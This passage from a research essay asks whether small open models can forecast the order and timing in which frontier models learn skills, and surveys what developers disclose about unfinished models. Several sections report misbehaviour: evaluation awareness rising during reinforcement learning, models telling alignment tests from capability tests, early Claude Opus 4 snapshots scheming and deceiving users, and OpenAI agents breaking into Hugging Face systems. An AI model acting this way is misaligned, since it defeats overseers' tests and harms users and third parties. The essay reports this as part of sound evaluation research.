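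The work by Snell and colleagues is the closest published attempt to forecast the onset of a skill. It partly overcomes the limit that Du and colleagues found for abilities still at chance. But larger open models had already shown a jump on all four benchmarks, so Snell and colleagues knew the ability would appear and only had to find the scale at which it would. A factor of four in compute is also small compared with the gap between any open suite and a frontier run.

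Predicting memorisation requires forecasts for individual passages rather than an overall score. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, used cheaper trial runs to predict which training passages a large Pythia model could reproduce word for word. A developer might want this forecast before paying for the full run, for example to remove personal information from the data. The Pythia models all trained on the same number of tokens, so a 2.8B trial run costs about a quarter as much as the 12B run.

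Precision and recall measure how good such a forecast is. Precision is the share of flagged passages that the large model memorises, and recall is the share of memorised passages that the trial run flagged. If a small model flags 100 passages and the large model memorises 90 of them, along with 410 others, precision is 90% but recall is only 18%. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues recommend how to use a given amount of compute to maximise recall, since missing a memorised passage is the more serious error. Larger models usually memorise more, so a small model is more likely to miss passages than to flag the wrong ones. Similarly, a small model's successes at a skill may predict a larger model's performance better than its failures do.

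### Which forecasts have held

The table compares the cases with a definite forecast. The second column gives the larger run's compute as a multiple of the largest run used to make the forecast.

| Quantity | Multiple | Forecast made | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's final loss | At least 10,000 | Just after the run began | Close match |
| GPT-4's coding score | At least 1,000 | Before the run ended | Close match, except on the easiest problems |
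| Final loss of Delphi's 25B model | About 300 | In advance | Within 0.2% |
| Loss of Marin's 535B model over its first 15% | At least 100 | About 4% into the run | Off by 0.058 nats on average |
| Average benchmark score of 1B models | About 4 | In retrospect | Off by 2.5 points, nearly always too low |
| Few-shot ability (Snell and colleagues) | Up to 4 | In retrospect | Accurate in some cases |

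Small models have predicted larger models' loss far better than their other properties, partly because unexpected results on individual skills mostly cancel out in the average. But the order in which models learn skills depends on those individual results. Two skills learned at nearly the same time can also swap places after a tiny change in either, much as a tiny error in the loss can shift the estimated best split between parameters and training text. A good forecast of loss, like a shared loss curve, is therefore weak evidence about learning order.

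Nobody appears to have published a forecast of a full learning order and then checked it on a larger model. Li and Liu come closest, since they forecast the course of training as well as its end. They also forecast that the size of a model's weights would grow and then shrink, as it did in larger held-out models, but their forecasts of the timing and height of the peak were less accurate.

### A registered test of learning order

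Researchers could run the missing test with existing models. Delphi's public release includes intermediate checkpoints, and its runs at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP each have three random seeds. A team could derive a learning order from models trained with up to 10²¹ FLOP, publish it, and then check it on the runs at 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, which used ten and a hundred times as much compute. Because the larger models are already public, the team would have to fix its predicted order before running any of the chosen skill tests on them.

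To keep differences in difficulty from inflating ρ, the team could choose ten skills in each of five narrow difficulty bands and calculate a rank correlation within each band. Two unrelated orders would give ρ above about 0.56 in a single band one time in twenty, so one band alone is too weak a test. The average over five independent bands would exceed 0.25 equally rarely, so it could detect even modest agreement.

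Measuring the skills is harder because, according to the Delphi card, accuracy stays near chance below about 10²¹ FLOP, even while the probabilities of correct answers improve smoothly. The team would therefore have to define a skill's onset as the point where the probability of a correct answer passes a threshold, fixed for that skill, at several checkpoints in a row. The team could also record the loss at which each skill appears in the small models, then use a forecast of the larger run's loss curve to predict how many tokens the larger model will need to learn it. This would test the timing as well as the order. Skills that never appear at 10²¹ FLOP would need a separate forecast, perhaps using the method of Snell and colleagues.

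The three seeds at 10²² FLOP show how much agreement to expect, since a forecast from smaller models is unlikely to do much better than a second run of the same size. The team should also compare its forecast with a simple one that ranks the skills by the small models' final scores, to see whether the detailed learning order improves the prediction.

Even if the prediction succeeded at a hundredfold, Delphi's largest run would still be about 5,000 times smaller than the Grok 4 estimate. The result would also apply only to models trained on one data mixture with one recipe. Marin's 535B run would be a harder second test because of its changes in data and context length. If an order registered from the Delphi models held there, it would have survived some of the changes in training that separate open suites from frontier runs.

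## What have frontier developers shown of their unfinished models?

What frontier developers publish about their unfinished models mostly concerns reinforcement learning or the weeks before release, when the model has already finished pretraining.

### Pretraining: one figure per model

No leading developer appears to have published skill scores from several points in the pretraining of a frontier model. The largest disclosure came on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist released the loss of its base models, which have finished pretraining but not post-training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) calls this measure log-perplexity and proposes it as a common measure for all developers. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, count 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested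 on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code.

Each model has a single figure, so the data show only where each run ended. OpenAI also named abilities it saw at particular values, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarises them. The perplexity column below assumes natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
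| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |

This is a learning order of a kind, measured by loss, but it comes from comparing finished models rather than following one model through training. A 2026 run presumably passed a loss of 0.91 early in pretraining. The figures don't show whether the model could already reason step by step at that point or still needed the post-training that GPT-4 had. Pachocki stressed that it would have been hard to predict which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

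The early rows may also be hard to compare with the later ones because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi notes a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer cuts the same code into 10% fewer tokens, the loss per token rises by about 11% even when the model predicts the code equally well. A score of 0.91 would become 1.01, a bigger change than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so real progress after GPT-4 could look like no progress.

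Cotra and Denain find that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the newer rate, OpenAI's models improve by the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about every six months. If the acceleration is real, a learning order confirmed on one frontier model would cover less of what its successor learns than it would have a few years ago. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI and compute, suspects that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that the test set is small.

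Informal remarks about unpublished models are weaker evidence. A reader asked a researcher at Conjecture, a London AI company, whether weight updates in such models looked like those in Pythia. The researcher replied that they were generally similar and mostly smooth, but gave no sizes or numbers and had hardly looked at how particular weights change together. Conjecture's models were probably far below frontier scale, and smooth weight updates are compatible with any learning order.

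### DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training curves

The fullest public record of a large model in training covers reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to turn its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, into a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without first showing it example answers. The base model has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of six, training the base model took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the Grok 4 estimate.

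At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and an automatic checker rewarded correct results and the required format. The training algorithm scores each answer against the others in its group of 16:

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

where r is the answer's own reward. Leaving the format reward aside, if four of the 16 answers are right, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the update makes answers like the right ones more likely. If none of them is right, all the rewards are equal and the question teaches the model nothing.

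This could lead models of different strength to learn skills in different orders during reinforcement learning. A model that solves a certain kind of problem 1% of the time gets at least one right answer in about 15% of groups, while one that solves it 0.1% of the time does so in fewer than 2%. A stronger base model can therefore start learning skills that a weaker one can't yet learn, even if both train on the same questions with the same algorithm.

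DeepSeek plotted R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, over 10,400 training steps. Accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while the answers to training questions grew steadily longer. Both curves jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. If a researcher dated a skill by when accuracy crossed a threshold near that jump, the date would partly reflect the higher limit.

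DeepSeek also reports a sudden increase in how often the model wrote "wait" when reconsidering a step. It calls this an "aha moment" and presents it as evidence that the model developed its own way of reasoning. In the best-known example, the model stops partway through solving an equation, writes that it has had an aha moment, and starts again. Some of the increase could simply come from longer answers. A rate per thousand tokens would remove that effect.

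DeepSeek released the finished models but not R1-Zero's intermediate checkpoints. Outsiders therefore can't test other skills at each stage, and one accuracy curve isn't enough to establish an order of learning.

### The "aha moment" in smaller models

Many groups tried to reproduce this result with smaller models, and their findings depended on the starting model and on what they counted. *SRPO* (2025) counted answers containing any of three groups of reflective phrases and found very few at the start of reinforcement learning but more as it went on. According to *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025), most groups likewise saw models reflect on their answers after reinforcement learning, but one saw this before any training, and another saw complex self-correction without the humanlike remarks. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports that when training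 started from instruction-tuned models, answers got shorter early on while accuracy improved. Rewarding length directly made the answers much longer but hardly changed accuracy.

DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model behind R1-Zero, also used self-reflective wording before any reinforcement learning, according to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). The paper also found that on nearly half of the questions where R1-Zero reflected in at least one of eight attempts, the reflective answers were no more accurate than the others. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested for the underlying ability instead of the wording. It gave models a line of reasoning that led to a wrong answer, added the word "Wait," and checked whether they corrected themselves. It found this ability throughout pretraining.

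*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) made the most careful comparison with open models. It measured how many times models write "wait" per thousand tokens while solving MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It did this at 120 checkpoints from many models' training histories, including pretraining, mid-training and reinforcement-learning (RL) checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. The table shows three of those histories. The RL rows are for models that, like R1-Zero, went straight from the base model to RL.

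| Model and stage | Problems solved (%) | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, end of pretraining | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B, after mid-training | 35.7 | 4.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B, finished base model | 51.2 | 4.94 |
| OLMo 3 7B, after RL | 84.9 | 12.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, base model | 16.9 | Below 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, after RL | 76.0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, base model | 10.8 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, after RL | 91.4 | Below 0.01 |

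OLMo 3 began to use the word "wait" during mid-training, whose data included written-out reasoning, and reinforcement learning then made the word much more frequent. Alibaba's Qwen models had hardly used the word before reinforcement learning, and they improved just as much without it. Across 18 reinforcement learning runs from base models that lacked the word, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, and only one model began to write "wait" at a noticeable rate. Of 14 models that started without the word and were then trained on example reasoning, 13 began to use it.

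These results suggest that R1-Zero's increase grew from a habit its base model already had. They also show that an item in a learning order can depend almost entirely on the training data. A small model trained on reasoning examples would use "wait" before it reached high accuracy on mathematics, while a larger one trained without them might never use it.

The 18 runs allow one small comparison between model sizes. The exception, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, wrote the word 0.29 times per thousand tokens after reinforcement learning. The 14-billion version, trained with the same recipe, wrote it 0.04 times, below the researchers' threshold of 0.05. The difference isn't good evidence of an effect of size, because this is a single pair and Kou and colleagues suspect that the smaller model had already been exposed to the habit in pretraining.

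Kou and colleagues also tested what the word signals. They gave each model the start of a correct solution, and a copy with one arithmetic error, and recorded whether a word of revision appeared within two sentences. Their measure of how well the word separates the two cases is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A model that reacts to 50% of errors and 16% of correct steps has a d′ of about 1. If it later reacts to 84% of errors and 50% of correct steps, d′ is still about 1, although it now writes such words much more often. During OLMo 3's reinforcement learning, the model became better at separating errors from correct steps, but it also became readier to raise the alarm in general. A frequency curve like DeepSeek's can't separate the two changes.

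*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) tracked reflection by asking GPT-4o to label four behaviours in models' answers during reinforcement learning, including backtracking and checking intermediate results. Kou and colleagues found that labels from automated judges can show the opposite trend to labels from humans, so people need to check any onset of reflection based on automated labels.

Of the disclosed trajectories, R1-Zero's use of "wait" has the closest counterpart in a small open model, but the measurements differ. Kou and colleagues tracked the word through OLMo 3's reinforcement learning, where it rose to 17.0 per thousand tokens at step 1,900 and ended the series at about 12.4. DeepSeek tracked it on different questions and over a much longer run. Each result comes from a single run, and a different reinforcement-learning recipe applied to the same OLMo 3 base model didn't multiply the word's frequency.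 If DeepSeek published sample answers from R1-Zero's intermediate checkpoints on MATH-500, others could apply the same measure without the weights.

### Snapshots from OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. It reports that evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is probably in a test, rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental reinforcement-learning run. Kou and colleagues note that, in the same study, hard-to-read terms in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model became more frequent during reinforcement learning.

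Two rates show whether awareness rose or fell, but they date its onset only roughly. Suppose the threshold for onset is 10%. Awareness would have reached it 43% of the way through the interval if it rose in a straight line, or 69% of the way through if it grew by a constant factor. A skill that appeared between those two points could have come before or after awareness.

A rise in evaluation awareness also complicates every other measurement of behaviour during training. If a model misbehaves less at a late checkpoint than at an early one, it may have lost the tendency or learned to recognise the test. This problem may grow in later models. Researchers at METR used AI agents to explore 19 tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. They found that recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart, often because an environment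 looks fake. They compared finished models, so their result doesn't show when in training the ability develops.

Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its models, describe earlier versions mostly when something went wrong. The card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, reports that early snapshots were too willing to follow harmful instructions from the operator of an application. Anthropic attributed this partly to accidentally omitting a fine-tuning dataset. Apollo Research tested an early snapshot, found that it schemed and deceived users at high rates, and advised against releasing it. Such reports show that behaviour can change a lot late in development, but a dataset missing from one run is weak evidence about the order in which models generally learn.

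METR's chart of capability scores for Anthropic's models may include pairs of 2026 points that come from the same model. dprkay (2026) inferred this in *dprkay's Shortform* from matching dates, and put the gap within each pair at 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress on METR's trend. Even if the inference is right, a change in an overall score doesn't show which skills the model learned first.

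Outside testers see more of unfinished models than the public does. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that assessors received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final candidates. SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology, had access to two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page describes tests that compared GPT-5.6 Sol with pre-release checkpoints. All of these checkpoints probably date from a few weeks before release, long after most of the skills in the small-model studies would have appeared.

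| Model | Points in time made public | What they measure | What stays private | Counterpart in open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Curves over 10,400 steps | AIME accuracy, answer length, use of "wait" | Weights from partway through | OLMo 3 7B, similar but not identical measure |
| OpenAI's experimental run | Two rates | Evaluation awareness | Checkpoints | None known |
| Claude Opus 4 | Early snapshots and the released model | Harmful compliance, scheming | The snapshots | None known |
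| GPT-5.5 | Two pre-release checkpoints | Biology knowledge and tasks | Both checkpoints | None known |
| OpenAI's base models | One figure for each of 13 models | Loss on OpenAI's code | The test set and all earlier points | None, since the test set is private |

Researchers could fill one of these gaps by testing whether evaluation awareness also rises across OLMo 3's public reinforcement-learning checkpoints. But a 7B model may seldom mention that it is being tested, and if the rate stays near zero, there would be no onset to compare.

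### Why developers keep checkpoints private

Developers' main stated reason for showing so little is competition. Pachocki acknowledges that even one loss figure per model gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes such figures as closely guarded trade secrets. A full series of checkpoints would reveal far more, including the model's design, how fast it learns and when the developer changed the data. Developers also keep training data secret. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI zero for disclosing how it acquires data. Without some knowledge of the data, outsiders can't estimate how often a frontier model practises each skill, an estimate the frequency argument needs.

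Misuse is a better reason to withhold late checkpoints than early ones. A model that hasn't finished safety training may answer dangerous requests, and developers can't recall weights once they are public. SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 outscored all of SecureBio's human experts on tests of biology knowledge. A checkpoint from the first 10 billion tokens can do almost nothing dangerous, and continuing its training would save very little compute over starting from scratch. The small-model studies also find that induction heads and many of the simplest skills appear in that part of the run.

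Storage costs money, but little compared with the run itself, and legal risk can matter more. Anthropic recently sold shares to the public, and thezvi points out that the company is in a quiet period until 14 December, when securities law makes it risky to publish new figures about its models.

Contracts also require secrecy from researchers who do gain access. An appendix to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes terms from its agreements with outside assessors. These terms classify unreleased versions and snapshots of a model as non-public, along with their outputs and anything an assessor creates by using them. So even after a model's release, an assessor who measured a learning order on its intermediate checkpoints would need OpenAI's written approval to publish the result. The confidentiality generally ends after two years, except for trade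 secrets, and OpenAI could well claim that the course of a training run is one.

### Scores without weights

A developer could publish the order in which its model learns without releasing any weights. The simplest way would be to run a fixed public set of tasks on saved checkpoints and publish the scores, along with the number of tokens each checkpoint had trained on. Running the 91 tasks of *What do Language Models Learn and When?* on twenty checkpoints would give 1,820 scores, though a frontier run would need closely spaced early checkpoints and some harder tasks.

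A developer that considers token counts too revealing could publish only the order in which its model passed each threshold. A ranked list, with any ties marked, would be enough to calculate ρ against an open suite. The list would not show how far into training the model passed each threshold, and outsiders would have to trust the developer's choice of checkpoints.

Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's code test set, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are comparable because both models use the same tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests measuring loss in bits per byte of text so that models with different tokenizers can be compared. He also says the industry will need other test sets, since Microsoft's access to OpenAI's was a special case.

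Loss figures from several points in one run would also help, but only alongside skill scores. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

### What embedded evaluators can see

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research bases its case for this on a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argues that the problem arose much too early in development for any test of a final checkpoint to have caught it.

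OpenAI has agreed to share some intermediate checkpoints with evaluators. It signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. Apollo Research will receive selected training checkpoints of public and unreleased models, along with relevant training data, for a four-month study of whether models might covertly work against their developers. METR will be able to sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish some findings.

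None of the published assignments includes the order in which a model learns its skills, and METR's covers only post-training. METR could still measure evaluation awareness at a dozen checkpoints in that run and publish the curve, which would show whether the rise from 2% to 20.6% repeats in a much larger run and when it begins. If Goodfire receives checkpoints from early enough in pretraining, it could check whether mechanisms such as induction heads form in the same order as in small models.

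Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. A learning curve with token counts would probably be among the first things redacted.

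Anthropic's arrangements are less clear. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that evaluators at Anthropic would be able to observe training and speak with staff, but doesn't mention copies of intermediate weights. The first evaluator will be Accenture, a consulting company that is already a business partner of Anthropic. Reuters's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports from evaluators that haven't worked with it before.

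METR has already had deeper access at Anthropic, where its staff spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 studying how much AI speeds up the company's research. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints the report in German. Anthropic showed METR measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, benchmark results for internal models and forecasts for future ones. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR says the public must therefore rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

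Comparing learning orders between companies may be even harder. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. No single team could then run the same tests on both developers' checkpoints during one assignment. Separate teams would have to agree in advance on tasks, thresholds and checkpoint spacing, and each developer would have to let the team embedded there publish its results.
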